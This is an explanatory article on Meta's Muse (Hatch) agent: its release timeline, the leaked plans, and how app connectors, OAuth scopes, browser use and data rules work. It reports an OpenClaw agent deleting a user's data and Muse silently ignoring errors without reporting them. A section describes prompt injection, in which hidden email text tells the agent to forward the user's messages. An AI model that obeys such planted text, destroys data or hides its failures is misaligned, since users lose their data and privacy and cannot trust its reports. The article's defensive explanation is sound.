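# Meta's Hatch agent, released as Muse: its connections to other apps and its customizable dashboard

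## What Hatch is and how an agent reaches other apps

Hatch was Meta's internal name for an AI agent aimed at ordinary consumers. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as sending an email, as well as answer questions. Meta released Hatch in the United States on 8 September 2026 under the name Muse. People message Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. The agent runs on a separate computer in Meta's cloud, so a task can continue after the user closes the app. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compared Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command.

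Suppose a colleague emails to ask for an hour next week, and the user tells Muse to find a time and reply. Muse can look for a free hour if the user has connected a calendar, and it can draft the answer if the user has connected an email account. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) uses a similar example and says that, according to Meta, Muse asks permission before it sends the reply. An ordinary chatbot could also write the reply, but the user would have to look up the free hour, paste it in and press send.

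Meta's own examples involve more steps. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, the agent turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu for a dinner party, and recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations.

Meta's programmers still call Muse "Hatch" in its code, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Sheasha is a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. Meta treats Muse Spark, the language model that runs the agent, as separate from Muse.

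### From Hatch to Muse

Meta modelled Hatch on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became hugely popular in AI circles at the start of 2026. Gizmodo describes it as software that takes simple commands through chat apps such as WhatsApp and operates the user's computer roughly as a person would. OpenClaw showed that a language model could carry out complex tasks from a short message if it had access to the user's computer and accounts. Its mistakes could also do harm. Summer Yue, a safety leader at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had deleted her data after she gave it access to her email.

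Accounts of what Yue lost differ. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* mentions files on her Mac, while Gizmodo's headline refers to her entire inbox. Either way, she had given the agent the access it needed.

The Engadget article *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor* says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, found OpenClaw exciting but thought it was too complicated for most people to set up. He wanted agents that were easier to use. Meta also reportedly tried to hire OpenClaw's creator, who went to OpenAI instead.

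The start date of work on Hatch is less certain than its release date. Sheasha writes that Meta's staff had been developing and using the agent since early 2026. Paul (2026) reported in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* that Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters the company had delayed the release in April to make the product more secure. But on 5 May, Mann cited people familiar with the project in *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called 'Hatch'* who said Meta was still training the agent. One of them said the goal for internal testing was the end of June.

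These dates are hard to reconcile. If the product was close enough to release in April for Meta to delay it, internal testing would usually have begun by then. Perhaps Mann's source meant a wider test across the company, after months of use by the team that built the agent. Or Shah may have meant that Meta decided in April to postpone a release planned for later. Neither Meta nor Mann explains the discrepancy. Shah and Sheasha were in a position to know, but both gave their accounts at the launch, when a long trial and a delay for security made the company look careful. "Early 2026" is therefore best read as Meta's own start date, which no outside source has confirmed.

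According to Engadget's account of the May report, Meta was testing its agents with models from Anthropic, a rival AI company, and aimed to launch towards the end of the year. On 24 August The Information, the technology news outlet Mann writes for, reported from internal documents that the launch could come within several weeks. Two days later, The Next Web's *Meta plans to launch its OpenClaw rival within weeks* (2026) noted that the product still had no commercial name.

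Meta released Hatch as Muse on 8 September. It was open to people aged 18 and over, at first only in the United States, as Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse; emphasizes safety and privacy* reported. By then the agent ran on Meta's own Muse Spark.

Muse launched in Canada ten days later, on 18 September (Blake, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*). It reached Japan, its first market outside North America, on 23 October (Japan Today, *Meta launches personal AI agent Muse in Japan*). On 6 November Meta added Spaces, which are trackers and planners that Muse builds from a user's description.

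Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November on phones, the web and WhatsApp, with support for local retailers and travel services (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*). Clifton (2026), in *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, called it the first AI agent from a Big Tech company in the country and expected regulators to watch it carefully.

Muse launched next in the European Union, on 7 December. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) reported that users in Romania and Germany could already see the app in their phones' stores, and Meta officially announced the launch about an hour later in *Meet Muse* (2026). Meta had told the European Commission beforehand, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 30 November. As of early December 2026, Muse is available in the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU. Meta has also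 promised a version for its AI glasses but has not yet released it.

### Connectors made with the other company

Much of what people want from Muse involves services that Meta does not own. Bland, whose service lets AI agents make phone calls, lists three ways for Muse to reach other services in its setup guide: built-in connectors, API credentials that the user supplies, and a web browser. The important difference between them is who has agreed to the access.

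An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that other programs can use to read data from a company's software or take actions in it. To find the free hour in the scheduling example, Muse could request next week's events from the calendar company's servers and receive a list of start and end times, without having to open the calendar and look at it. A connector is a ready-made API link between the agent and another service.

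Sheasha writes that Meta worked closely with each provider to integrate the provider's API for the first set of connectors. Meta also wrote skills to help the agent make sensible use of the commands these APIs make possible. A skill is a file of written instructions that tells the agent how to use a connector or do a certain kind of task. A calendar skill might tell Muse to check the user's time zone before it proposes an hour, and to count an all-day event marked "travel" as busy.

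The user still has to give the agent access to a particular account, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without receiving the password. Optimizely, a marketing software company, describes a typical example with its agent, Opal. A pop-up window opens, and the user logs in to the other service there and grants Opal permission to access the account. The other service then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software attaches to each later request as proof of the permission.

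A token can give access to only part of an account. Each permission within an OAuth grant is called a scope, and reading mail and sending mail can be separate scopes. If the user in the example grants only the read scope, Muse can read the colleague's message, but the email company's servers will reject any attempt to send a reply from that account. Meta offers this choice for email, but GeekRadar notes that Muse can separate reading from writing only where the other service supports the distinction.

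An agent's maker can add further limits. Anthropic lets users of its assistant Claude set each permission to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked". According to its help page, these settings can only narrow what the connected service already permits. Likewise, with any connector that works through an API, no setting in the agent's app can create a permission that the other company has not offered.

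The company and the user have therefore both consented when Muse uses one of these connectors. The company has opened its API and worked with Meta on the link, and the user has logged in and approved the scopes. Connectors are the most orderly way for Muse to reach another app, but they also depend the most on the other company's decisions. A shop may let Muse track an order but not place one, and it may change or withdraw its API. Users also have to log in again when tokens expire. Connectors vary by country too. Meta did not name its local partners for the EU launch, and GeekRadar warns that users elsewhere can infer little about their own retailers from an integration in Britain.

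### Connectors that Muse writes

Meta cannot prepare a connector for every service, so Muse can write some itself. According to Sheasha, it can do this for any service that has an API or a command-line interface (CLI), a program that people operate by typing commands.

For example, once a user gives Muse credentials for a Bland account, Muse can place calls, send texts and read the results through Bland's API. It could call a restaurant that doesn't take online bookings. Bland also supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to agents, but in its guide Bland directs Muse users to the plain API because Muse does not list MCP among its ways of connecting.

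Consent is looser here. The user agrees by supplying the credentials, but the company agrees only in a general way, by publishing an API and giving its customers keys under its developer terms. It may never have dealt with Meta, or considered that a consumer's agent would write the program that uses the key. Bland evidently welcomes Muse, since it wrote a guide for it. Other companies may have meant their public APIs for quite different customers.

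Connections like these need maintenance. Sacra's *Reliable Cross-Account API Integrations* draws on an interview with a head of product at a software start-up who had built custom API connections for two other agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Connecting an agent to one app was easier than making it work across personal, work and side-project accounts, which required scopes for Gmail and Google Calendar, a separate login for every account, and a regular check to stop tokens from "silently expiring".

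That is one person's experience, and it was not with Muse. But switching agents would not remove the problem, because the service that issues a token decides when it expires. A connector that Muse wrote for one person can also fail "silently", without anybody at Meta knowing, and the user may find out only when an expected reply was never sent. If a connector that Meta built stops working, many users will notice and Meta has good reason to repair it.

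### The browser

Some services have no public API. For these, Muse can fall back on browser use, operating a website through its own web browser as a person would. tbreak, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the user supplies the necessary credentials. Muse then loads the page, finds the right box or button, types or clicks, and reads the result. The browser runs on the agent's cloud computer, and Axios notes that the user can see it.

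This method reaches far more of the internet than connectors do, because nearly every company has a website. The user agrees by logging in, and nobody has to ask the other company, which may object. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. The user would then lose the account, even though Meta built the agent.

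Browser access also lacks scopes, because few websites offer a login that allows looking but not buying. Once Muse is logged in to a shop's website, it can in principle do nearly everything the user can, including changing the delivery address. The other company's servers enforce the limits on an API connection, whereas Meta's own software mostly enforces them in the browser. This is chiefly done by Sentinel, a second program on the same cloud computer that checks what Muse sends to the internet and asks the user when it needs permission.

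Browser use is also fragile because companies redesign their pages, logins time out, and many sites run tests meant to keep automated visitors away. Paul reports that one Meta employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly, and found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without reporting them. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, complained that he had to log in again several times within a few minutes. Paul does not say whether the problem was with Muse's own login or a website's, so Bosworth's complaint is weaker evidence about browser use than the ticket case.

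### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Consent and working logins do not protect against prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in an email or web page for instructions from its user. For example, the email asking for an hour next week could come from a stranger and contain, below the signature, an instruction in white text on a white background to forward the ten latest messages to another address. A person would not see that line, but Muse would process it along with the user's request and might follow both.

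OAuth would not stop this, because the token is genuine and the user allowed the agent to read and send mail. A narrow scope reduces the damage, since an agent that may only read mail cannot forward it from that account. The agent could still try to leak the contents another way, such as by typing them into a web page, so an agent with both an inbox and a browser is harder to protect than one with either alone.

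Meta trained the model to be wary of prompt injection but does not claim to have solved the problem. Sheasha writes that any agent of this kind "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads", and that Meta designed the system assuming an attack may be under way. The company pays outsiders who find such weaknesses, offering up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

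## What the August 2026 reports said

Most press accounts of Hatch from late August 2026 go back to one article, The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks*. Jyoti Mann, who had also first reported the project in May, published it after reviewing internal Meta documents. It appeared on the afternoon of 24 August, California time, when it was already 25 August in much of Europe and Asia, and many of the retellings are dated the 25th.

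Mann reported that Meta planned to launch Hatch "as soon as the next several weeks" and aimed to release a new AI model, Watermelon, in October. Outlets that retold the article also relayed plans for connections to five outside services, a customizable dashboard with fitness trackers and trip planners, and a premium subscription that might cost $199.99 a month. Meta was also preparing a separate WhatsApp feature that would let people talk to other companies' agents. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment on the documents, according to The News International's *Meta’s new Hatch AI agent* (2026).

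The accounts mostly agree on which services the documents named, but differ on what Meta had done with those services and whether the dashboard was an upcoming feature or part of an experiment.

### The five services

ClawBeat's *Meta's paid AI agent Hatch launches soon* (2026) described Hatch as "designed to integrate" with DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Outlook. The News International wrote that the agent would "navigate and interact directly" with these services. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Meta готує запуск нового AI-агента, який зможе діяти замість користувача* (2026) said only that Meta was training Hatch to work with them.

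Integrating with a service usually means building a connector to it, and many readers would also take "integration" to mean that the two companies had made a deal. Training an agent to use a service requires neither, so a developer can teach one to order food on DoorDash without contacting the company.

The best evidence on this point is Mann's first article about Hatch, which The Information published on 5 May. Mann named the same five services and explained why they mattered. A person familiar with the project said that Meta had built "sandboxed" web environments where it could test the agent on simulations of real websites. Repeating the report, Digital Today described these as virtual environments for testing Hatch safely, and Gizmodo described them as closed software systems that mimic the sites.

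A simulation of this kind looks and behaves like a website but has no connection to the real business. In an imitation of DoorDash, the restaurants and prices could all be invented. The developer might ask the agent to order two vegetarian pizzas and have a program check whether the basket contains the right items. If the agent makes a mistake, nobody has to pay for the order. The developer can then reset the site and repeat the task, thousands of times if necessary. Mann did not describe Meta's environments in this much detail, but AI developers commonly use simulated websites in this way.

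The August retellings very probably repeat the May list. All five names recur, and several August accounts still describe training. The Next Web, for example, wrote that Meta had trained Hatch to reach services people already use. The word "integrate" has the weakest support. ClawBeat labels its text as AI-generated, and that text condenses another news site's retelling of Mann's article, so either site could have introduced the word.

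"Trained to work with" is the safer wording because none of these August accounts mentions an agreement between Meta and any of the five companies, and a deal with DoorDash or Microsoft would have been news. Some doubt remains because the account of the simulated websites came from one unnamed person in May, while the August article drew on documents that may have described more than that. Meta could also have signed agreements in the meantime.

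Hatch's practice on imitation web pages also suggests that Meta expected it to reach these services through a browser, which requires no cooperation from the companies that run them. Meta could still have planned API connectors for some of the five.

### How the claims grew and shrank

In the May article, Mann wrote only that Meta wanted Hatch to perform "a range of tasks", and mentioned the five simulated websites as an example of the training work. Within a week, on 11 May, Shopifreaks' *Meta is building an AI shopping tool in Instagram* (2026) gave the goal as tasks "such as ordering food on DoorDash, buying gifts on Etsy", reading Reddit, finding restaurants on Yelp and managing email in Outlook. These are sensible guesses about what each simulation was for, but Shopifreaks presented them as Meta's aims for the product and mentioned the simulations only afterwards.

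Enterprise DNA, which writes for business owners and data professionals, correctly described the simulated sites as a training tool, but also said Meta was about to offer agents to more than two billion daily Instagram users. PYMNTS's *Meta Eyes $200-Per-Month Price Tag for Hatch AI Agent* likewise placed Hatch inside Instagram. Mann's May article covered both Hatch and a shopping tool for Instagram, and the retellings may have confused the two. Meta eventually gave Muse its own app.

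Other accounts left out details. The Next Web took its list of services from another outlet, RuntimeWire, and named only four, omitting Yelp. Ramesh (2026), in *Meta to develop an AI agent platform Hatch for task completion*, omitted all five services and the dashboard, and instead listed potential capabilities such as comparing products, booking tables and tracking deliveries. These are common examples of what an agent can do, and Ramesh does not trace them to the documents.

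Meta's Hatch could also be confused with an unrelated company of the same name, owned by Yelp, which makes AI software that helps service businesses manage enquiries from possible customers. Yelp bought the company in January 2026 for $270 million, plus $30 million to retain its employees. A search for Hatch and Yelp together may therefore return results about this acquisition, which has nothing to do with Meta. The Next Web added a clarification about this to its article on 28 August.

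### The memo with a different list

On 27 August, Hugh Langley of Business Insider reported on an internal Meta memo about Hatch. According to a summary by Drecksler, who edits the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, Hatch "plugs into" email, calendars and apps such as Spotify, Instagram and the restaurant booking service OpenTable. The agent could fill in forms, buy things and do research, and it would ask before doing anything sensitive. Users could name their agent and choose how it talked and what it focused on.

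Email is the only item this list shares with the five services. The Next Web noted the difference and added that Meta had confirmed neither list. The two are compatible if they describe different things. DoorDash, Etsy and the others were sites on which Meta trained the agent, whereas the memo listed for staff what a working version could connect to. Crowdfund Insider's *Meta Trials Consumer AI Agent for Everyday Online Tasks* made this distinction, saying that the agent "can connect to" the services in the memo and that Meta had trained prototypes to work with DoorDash and the other sites.

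The memo is also better evidence about connections because its sender had used the product. The manager who circulated it wrote that his agent, which he had named Veda, had found him a dog sitter, bought a Father's Day gift and fixed his sleep. Father's Day fell on 21 June in the United States in 2026, so he was probably using Hatch by the middle of that month, which is consistent with both Mann's and Meta's accounts of when staff began to use it. However, he was recommending the product to other employees, and "fixed his sleep" could mean anything from a bedtime reminder to a detailed plan that used data from a watch.

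Neither list settles which connectors Meta later released.

### The dashboard in the prototype

ClawBeat wrote that Hatch would give users "a customizable dashboard for functionalities like fitness tracking or trip planning". Readers could easily take this to mean that Meta had built a fitness tracker and a trip planner that users could arrange on a screen.

Three other accounts describe the dashboard as part of an early prototype. According to InternetUA, the prototype had a panel that displayed tools and functions the agent had made. The Next Web, citing RuntimeWire's account of the documents, reported the same and gave a fitness tracker and a travel itinerary as examples of such tools. The News International wrote that users could view skills the agent had built on the dashboard.

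Reports from June support these three. On 3 June, The Information, which had seen images of test versions, published an article about Hatch's possible price. PYMNTS reported that the images showed Hatch sending emails for users and "vibe coding", which means making software by describing it to an AI system in ordinary language. The Decoder's *Meta's Hatch AI agent could cost up to $200 a month* explained that people describe what they need and Hatch builds a working tool from the description. A dashboard would have been a natural place to find those tools again.

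The August dashboard was most likely a page in an early prototype that displayed what the agent had made. If so, the fitness tracker was an example of what someone might ask for, and Meta may not have planned a fitness product. A user could presumably have asked for a houseplant tracker instead.

None of these accounts explains where a fitness tracker would get its data. It might have read runs from a watch or health app, or users might have had to type them in. "Customizable" could mean that users could rearrange the page, or only that they could ask for different tools. The News International's word "skills" is also unclear. A skill in Muse is a file of instructions for the agent, while a tracker is something the user looks at, and the documents could have been referring to either.

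A prototype shows that someone at Meta thought the idea worth trying, but it doesn't commit the company to a release. Meta did release something similar, Spaces, about two months after it launched Muse.

### The plans and the release

Leaked documents are good evidence of what people in a company intended when they wrote them, but weaker evidence of what the company will do, because executives change their minds and engineers miss deadlines. They cannot show that another company has agreed to take part unless they include a contract or correspondence between the two. Readers can check several of the reported plans for Hatch against the product, which Meta released fifteen days after Mann's August article.

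| | Reported before the release | At the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US launch | July (reported in June); as soon as the next several weeks (reported in August) | 8 September |
| Free version | Planned | Available |
| Paid versions | "Hatch Plus", with five to ten times the free limits; a top price of $199.99 a month under consideration | $20 and $100 a month |
| Model | Anthropic's Claude during development, then Meta's Muse Spark | Muse Spark |

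The July date comes from The Decoder's account of the June article, and Meta missed it by more than five weeks. The August prediction was more accurate, but it was easier to get right because it was made two weeks ahead rather than two months, and "as soon as" gives only the earliest date. Meta could have launched in October without contradicting The Information. The News International gave a narrower window of late August or early September, which the 8 September release just about fits.

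Meta also switched the agent to its own models, as planned. During development it had used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which it intended to replace before the launch, according to The Next Web.

At launch the most expensive subscription cost $100 a month, about half the $199.99 reported in the press. That doesn't make Mann's reporting wrong, because The Information had written in June only that Meta was "considering" the higher price. The Next Web's headline went further and announced a launch "at up to $199.99", although the article itself said Meta had not settled the price and called the figure "a proposal, not a price list".

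It is also unclear what the $199.99 would have bought. The Next Web treated it as the price of Hatch Plus. The Decoder described a free version and Hatch Plus and said Hatch could cost up to $200, but did not explicitly say that Hatch Plus would cost that much. Meta eventually released two paid tiers, and if it was already considering more than one, Hatch Plus may have been a cheaper one.

The most reliable part of the leaked pricing plans was the offer of a free version with paid upgrades. Mark Zuckerberg said publicly in an essay on 10 August that Meta would build personal agents for billions of people, offer free versions, and charge those who wanted more computing capacity. Meta had good reasons to want paying customers, since advertising supplied about 98% of its revenue in the second quarter and the company expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026.

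Jeremiah Dillon, who works in product marketing at the data company Confluent, told The Next Web that there was exactly zero market for a consumer version of OpenClaw at $199.99. He later suggested that the price might reflect Meta's costs, saying he could believe that Meta was paying Anthropic that much per user, on average, for the model. That was speculation, but agents can be very expensive to run. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, ran up a $1.3 million bill in one month by running agents at scale.

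When Muse came out, Meta executive Alexandr Wang told Axios that the vast majority of users should be able to do what they need within the free tier, and that subscriptions for "real power users" help Meta cover the cost of computing. Muse carries no advertising, though Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If Dillon was right about the bills from Anthropic, the switch to Muse Spark may have helped Meta halve the top price. Meta may also have decided that too few people would pay $199.99, or it may be keeping a more expensive tier for later.

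## Meta's account of how apps are connected

The leaked documents left open which connectors Meta would release. Meta gave its own account on 8 September in the launch announcement and Sheasha's long technical post. Some of its claims are easy to check. Anyone with the app can see whether it lets users choose between read-only access to their mail and permission to send it too, so Meta would gain nothing by inventing that option. But outsiders can't inspect Meta's advertising systems to confirm that users' conversations stay out of them. Meta's public promise is still some evidence that they do, since regulators can punish a company that deceives its customers. The promise is good evidence of what Meta has committed to, but weaker evidence of what its software does. Neither document can show how often a connector fails.

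Meta's admissions are easier to believe than its assurances, because a company has little reason to make up problems with its own product. Sheasha writes that Meta's staff gave the agent their inboxes, their calendars and a shell, a program for typing commands straight to a computer. They let it run unattended, which "didn't always work out as planned". The best check on any particular connection is a statement from the other company involved, and Spotify, Shopify and Bland have all described theirs.

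### How Meta makes a connector

Each of the first connectors pairs the provider's API with a skill that Meta wrote. The skill is important because, according to Sheasha, Meta trained the model for "zero-shot tool calling using CLIs and skills". "Zero-shot" means that the model can use a tool it has never practised with by reading instructions when it needs them.

In a connector to a music service, for example, the service's API might offer commands to search for a track, start playing it and add it to a playlist. Meta's engineers write the software that sends these commands along with the user's token. Somebody then writes the skill, which explains when to use each command. A search for a famous song may return a dozen recordings, so the skill might include an instruction to choose the studio version unless the user asks for a live one. When a request comes in, Muse reads the skill, picks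 a command, sends it and reads the response. Sheasha says Meta "iterated on" its skills, which presumably means that staff watched the agent make mistakes and rewrote the instructions.

Because this knowledge is in a text file, Meta can correct a connector without retraining the model. The same design also lets Muse write its own connectors by reading a service's published API documentation, writing a small program that sends the commands, and saving instructions for next time. Sheasha says each user's cloud computer is powerful enough for jobs such as compiling the agent's code and developing custom skills.

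Skills can't guarantee that the model follows them. Even if a skill includes an instruction never to delete a playlist without asking, Muse could misread the instruction or lose track of it during a long task. Withholding the scope for deleting playlists protects them more reliably.

By the end of September there was a third way to make a connector. Cross (2026), in *Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe*, reported that outside vendors can build their own through a Meta programme at muse.ai/platform. Consent is clearest for these connectors, because a company that builds one has agreed to let Muse connect to its service. Their quality is less certain, because Sheasha's statement that Meta worked closely with each provider covers only the set available at launch. If vendors also write the skills, a shop could word its instructions so that Muse favours the shop's own products,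 and users would depend on Meta to notice.

### What Muse can connect to

Meta tends to name types of service rather than companies. In its announcement, Meta mentioned email and, for payments, Stripe's Link. It promised Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout, and the password manager 1Password for later. Sheasha adds Instagram and Facebook. Keverenge (2026) wrote in *Spotify just gave Meta Muse the keys to your music* on 24 September that Muse already worked with calendars, health apps and shopping as well. Meta didn't name an email provider in the announcement, so Outlook may or may not have been available on the first day. It also didn't mention the other four services from the August reports.

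Sheasha writes that Muse is most useful when people connect it to their email "and other systems like your car or your home". This doesn't make clear whether Meta built connectors for cars and household devices before the launch or users had to ask Muse to write them.

On 20 September, twelve days after the launch, *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the first expansion of the list of connections.

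| Kind of service | What Muse can connect to | Earliest date known (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email | Providers not named | 8 September |
| Payments | Link; Shop Pay promised | 8 September |
| Meta's own apps | Instagram and Facebook | 8 September |
| Car and home | Mentioned by Meta, products not named | 8 September |
| Restaurants | OpenTable, according to press accounts | 8 September |
| Music | Spotify | 23 September |
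| Calendars, health, shopping | Mostly not named | 24 September at the latest |
| Advertising | Ad accounts, and analytics for Instagram and Facebook | 29 September |
| Business software | Shopify, Stripe, QuickBooks, Slack, Zoom, Canva, Figma, GitHub | 29 September |

AInauten's launch-day summary, *Meta Introduces Muse, an A.I. Agent That Can Send Your Emails*, already listed Spotify and OpenTable among the apps that Muse connects to, but Spotify did not announce its integration until 23 September. Keverenge called Spotify the first major music-streaming service to join Muse.

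The August memo may explain the gap. It described a staff version that already connected to both services, so Meta probably had a working Spotify connector before the launch and opened it to the public two weeks later. Journalists at the launch could easily have heard it described as already available. Muse may also have been able to reach Spotify from the start, through its browser or a connector it wrote itself, in which case the announcement introduced a better connection. Either way, 23 September is the safer date because it comes from Spotify.

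The evidence for OpenTable is weaker. The memo and the launch-day summary both name it, but their information probably comes from Meta, and "connects to" could mean either that the agent visits OpenTable's website in a browser or that Meta has an agreement with the company.

Once a user has connected Spotify, Muse can play music, podcasts and audiobooks, save tracks to the user's library, look for new material and build playlists. Keverenge adds that it can use the user's calendar to start the right music or podcast at the right time. Muse has to combine two connections to do that. For example, it might read in the calendar that the user goes running at seven, then tell Spotify what to play at that time. Spotify never sees the calendar, but it can learn something about the user's plans from Muse's commands, especially if Muse names a playlist after the event. As a user connects more services,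 Muse will more often use information from one to decide what to do in another.

Shopify has one role for shoppers and another for merchants. RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta's Muse AI Agent* reported that Shopify has made its merchants' products available to Muse. Muse searches the Shopify Catalog for relevant products, and the user can buy them in the app with Shop Pay. Searching the catalogue doesn't require access to anyone's account, so Meta and Shopify handle the connection between them and the user has little to do until it is time to pay. The Shopify connector for small businesses is for the people who run the shops.

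### The connections for small businesses

Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) introduced Muse for Small Business on 29 September as an agent that works in the background towards a business's goals. Its connectors link it to the software small companies use for their records and daily work. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs*, lists Zoom for video meetings, Figma and Canva for design, Stripe for taking payments, GitHub for code, QuickBooks for accounts, Slack for staff messages, and Shopify for online shops, "and more". Stripe, like Shopify, now connects to Muse for both customers and merchants. Muse can pay for a customer's order through Stripe's Link service and read a merchant's takings through the Stripe connector.

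Muse can also connect to a business's advertising accounts and the analytics for its Instagram and Facebook pages, according to *Meta now has a version of Muse just for small businesses* (Bell, 2026). A florist could ask which posts brought in the most visitors before Valentine's Day and have Muse prepare a similar advertisement.

Cross reports that any new ad campaign Muse creates stays paused in Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to run advertisements on Meta's apps, until a person activates it there. This limit also applies when Muse uses the 29 advertising tools that Meta opened to AI programs in April 2026. If Muse misreads a budget of $50 as $500, no money is spent unless someone activates the campaign without noticing the mistake.

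Meta could do this easily because it owns both ends of the connection, but it doesn't own QuickBooks. If Muse enters an invoice there twice, the error will go straight into the accounts unless QuickBooks requires a confirmation or the user has told Muse to ask first.

Business accounts also hold other people's information. A Slack workspace contains employees' messages, and a Shopify account contains customers' names and addresses. The owner who connects these accounts decides to share that information on behalf of all these people, most of whom will never see the permission screen.

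### Connecting an app, step by step

The user first chooses which apps Muse may reach. With a connector that Meta has prepared, the user then usually signs in through OAuth.

When no prepared connector exists, the user has more to do. Bland tells customers who already have an account to ask Muse to connect Bland and then to enter their API key, a long password meant for programs, in a secure prompt that Muse opens for credentials. People without an account can try to let Muse do most of the work:

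1. Muse asks Bland's servers to start a sign-up and receives a web link and a short code, which it shows to the user.
2. The user opens the link, creates an account or signs in, chooses a paid plan or free credits, and approves the request.
3. Muse keeps checking with Bland until the approval comes through, and then collects a new API key.
4. The user confirms with Muse that it has saved the key and finished the connection, before asking it to call anybody.

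Televisions use much the same method when they show a code for the viewer to enter on a phone. The user never has to copy the key, and types any password on Bland's own page. Bland warns that this works only if Muse can make web requests, wait for the approval and store the key, and tells users to return to the first method if it can't. Bland wrote the guide for its own customers, so the warning suggests that it wasn't sure Muse could always do all three.

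Meta says people choose whether Muse can only read their email or also send messages for them. Axios describes a broader system in which users set read and write access separately, choose finer permissions within a service, and limit access by task, service, transaction or time. A user might let Muse into a travel account for only one booking, or only until the end of the week.

Meta does not explain in the announcement where it enforces the choice between reading and sending. Muse might ask the email company for a token that allows only reading, in which case the company's servers would refuse to send anything, even if an attacker controlled the agent. Or Muse might hold a token that allows both, while Meta's own software blocks sending. This option would normally look the same to the user but would offer less protection if Meta's software failed.

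Users can often check who enforces a read-only limit on their email, because the email company's permission screen normally lists what they are about to grant when they sign in. If they chose read-only access and the list still includes sending mail, the limit depends on Meta.

Meta says people can change Muse's access to a connected app whenever they want. To widen it, they will usually have to go through the other company's permission screen again. A setting in Muse may be enough to narrow it, but the old access token could still allow the wider access until Muse replaces the token or the user revokes it.

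### Disconnecting an app

Meta also lets people disconnect a service at any time. Disconnecting in the Muse app should stop the agent from using its token or key, but it is safest to withdraw the permission at the other company too, because that makes every copy of the token or key useless. Bland lets customers do this under the API keys in their settings, and most large email and calendar companies have a page that lists the programs connected to an account.

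Closing the connection prevents new access but does not by itself remove what Muse has already copied. After two months of reading a user's inbox, for example, Muse may have saved attachments as files, stored in its memory that the user's sister is allergic to nuts, and quoted emails in its conversations with the user. It may also have passed information to other services, for instance by adding an address from an email to a calendar.

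In the launch announcement, Meta doesn't say what happens to these copies after a user disconnects an app. It does say users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. That might work for the nut allergy, but only if the user knows Muse has remembered it, and Meta doesn't say whether forgetting a fact also deletes the file or conversation it came from.

Meta has made a clearer promise about its AI glasses. *How to disconnect apps from AI glasses* says that when owners disconnect an app, "associated data will be removed from Meta AI." This covers music services, fitness trackers and messaging apps, which are among the kinds of service people connect to Muse. But the promise may not apply to Muse, because the glasses work through the Meta AI app, while Muse keeps each user's data on a separate computer. Until Meta makes a similar promise for Muse, users are safer assuming that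 the copies remain after they disconnect an app.

### Meta's rules on connected data

Meta stores the data from connected services, along with the credentials for them, on Muse Secure VM, the separate cloud computer it gives each user's agent. Sheasha writes that Muse sends "limited data" out of that computer when it needs to for inference and telemetry. Inference means running the language model, so if a user asks for a summary of an email, the text of that email has to go to the model. Telemetry means reports on how the software is working, such as a record that a connector failed. It is hard to tell how limited the data is, because an agent that reads a hundred emails to answer one question may need to send all of them to the model.

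Meta says Muse "doesn't share a person's conversations or the data in their VM" with the company's ad systems. The promise appears broad, since the VM holds everything Muse has copied from other services, but it doesn't cover the information other companies receive when Muse runs errands for a user. If Muse buys running shoes, the shop has a record of the purchase, and many shops report their sales to Meta to find out whether their ads worked. Meta's ad systems could therefore receive a record of the purchase from the shop.

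The small-business version also makes the wording of Meta's rule harder to interpret, because Meta wrote it three weeks before adding the ad accounts. When the florist asks Muse to create an advertisement, Muse has to send the text and the budget to Meta's ad systems. The sensible reading of the rule is that Meta won't use data from Muse to target advertisements unless the user has asked for something that requires it.

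The rule on training protects users less by default. Meta says people can opt out of having their interactions used to train its AI models, which means that Meta may use them until a person opts out. Axios confirms that Meta can use people's queries by default and that a setting turns this off.

Meta does not define "interaction" in the announcement. The term certainly covers the user's own messages to Muse. It might also cover a friend's email that Muse reads to answer one of those messages, and the friend has no setting to change. Meta also doesn't say whether opting out affects data it has already collected, and removing the influence of particular data from a trained model is difficult. Users who object would do best to opt out before connecting an inbox.

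Meta promised a stricter version, Muse Confidential VM, for later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole computer, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can access data on the standard version, whatever its rules on doing so. The model would still need to read an email to summarise it, and Meta did not explain in the announcement how it would protect the text during that step.

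## What the five named services allow

Meta reportedly trained Hatch to work with DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Microsoft's Outlook. Meta can let users choose what Muse may do, but the company that owns each service decides what its API includes, which programs may use the API and whether an automated browser may visit its website.

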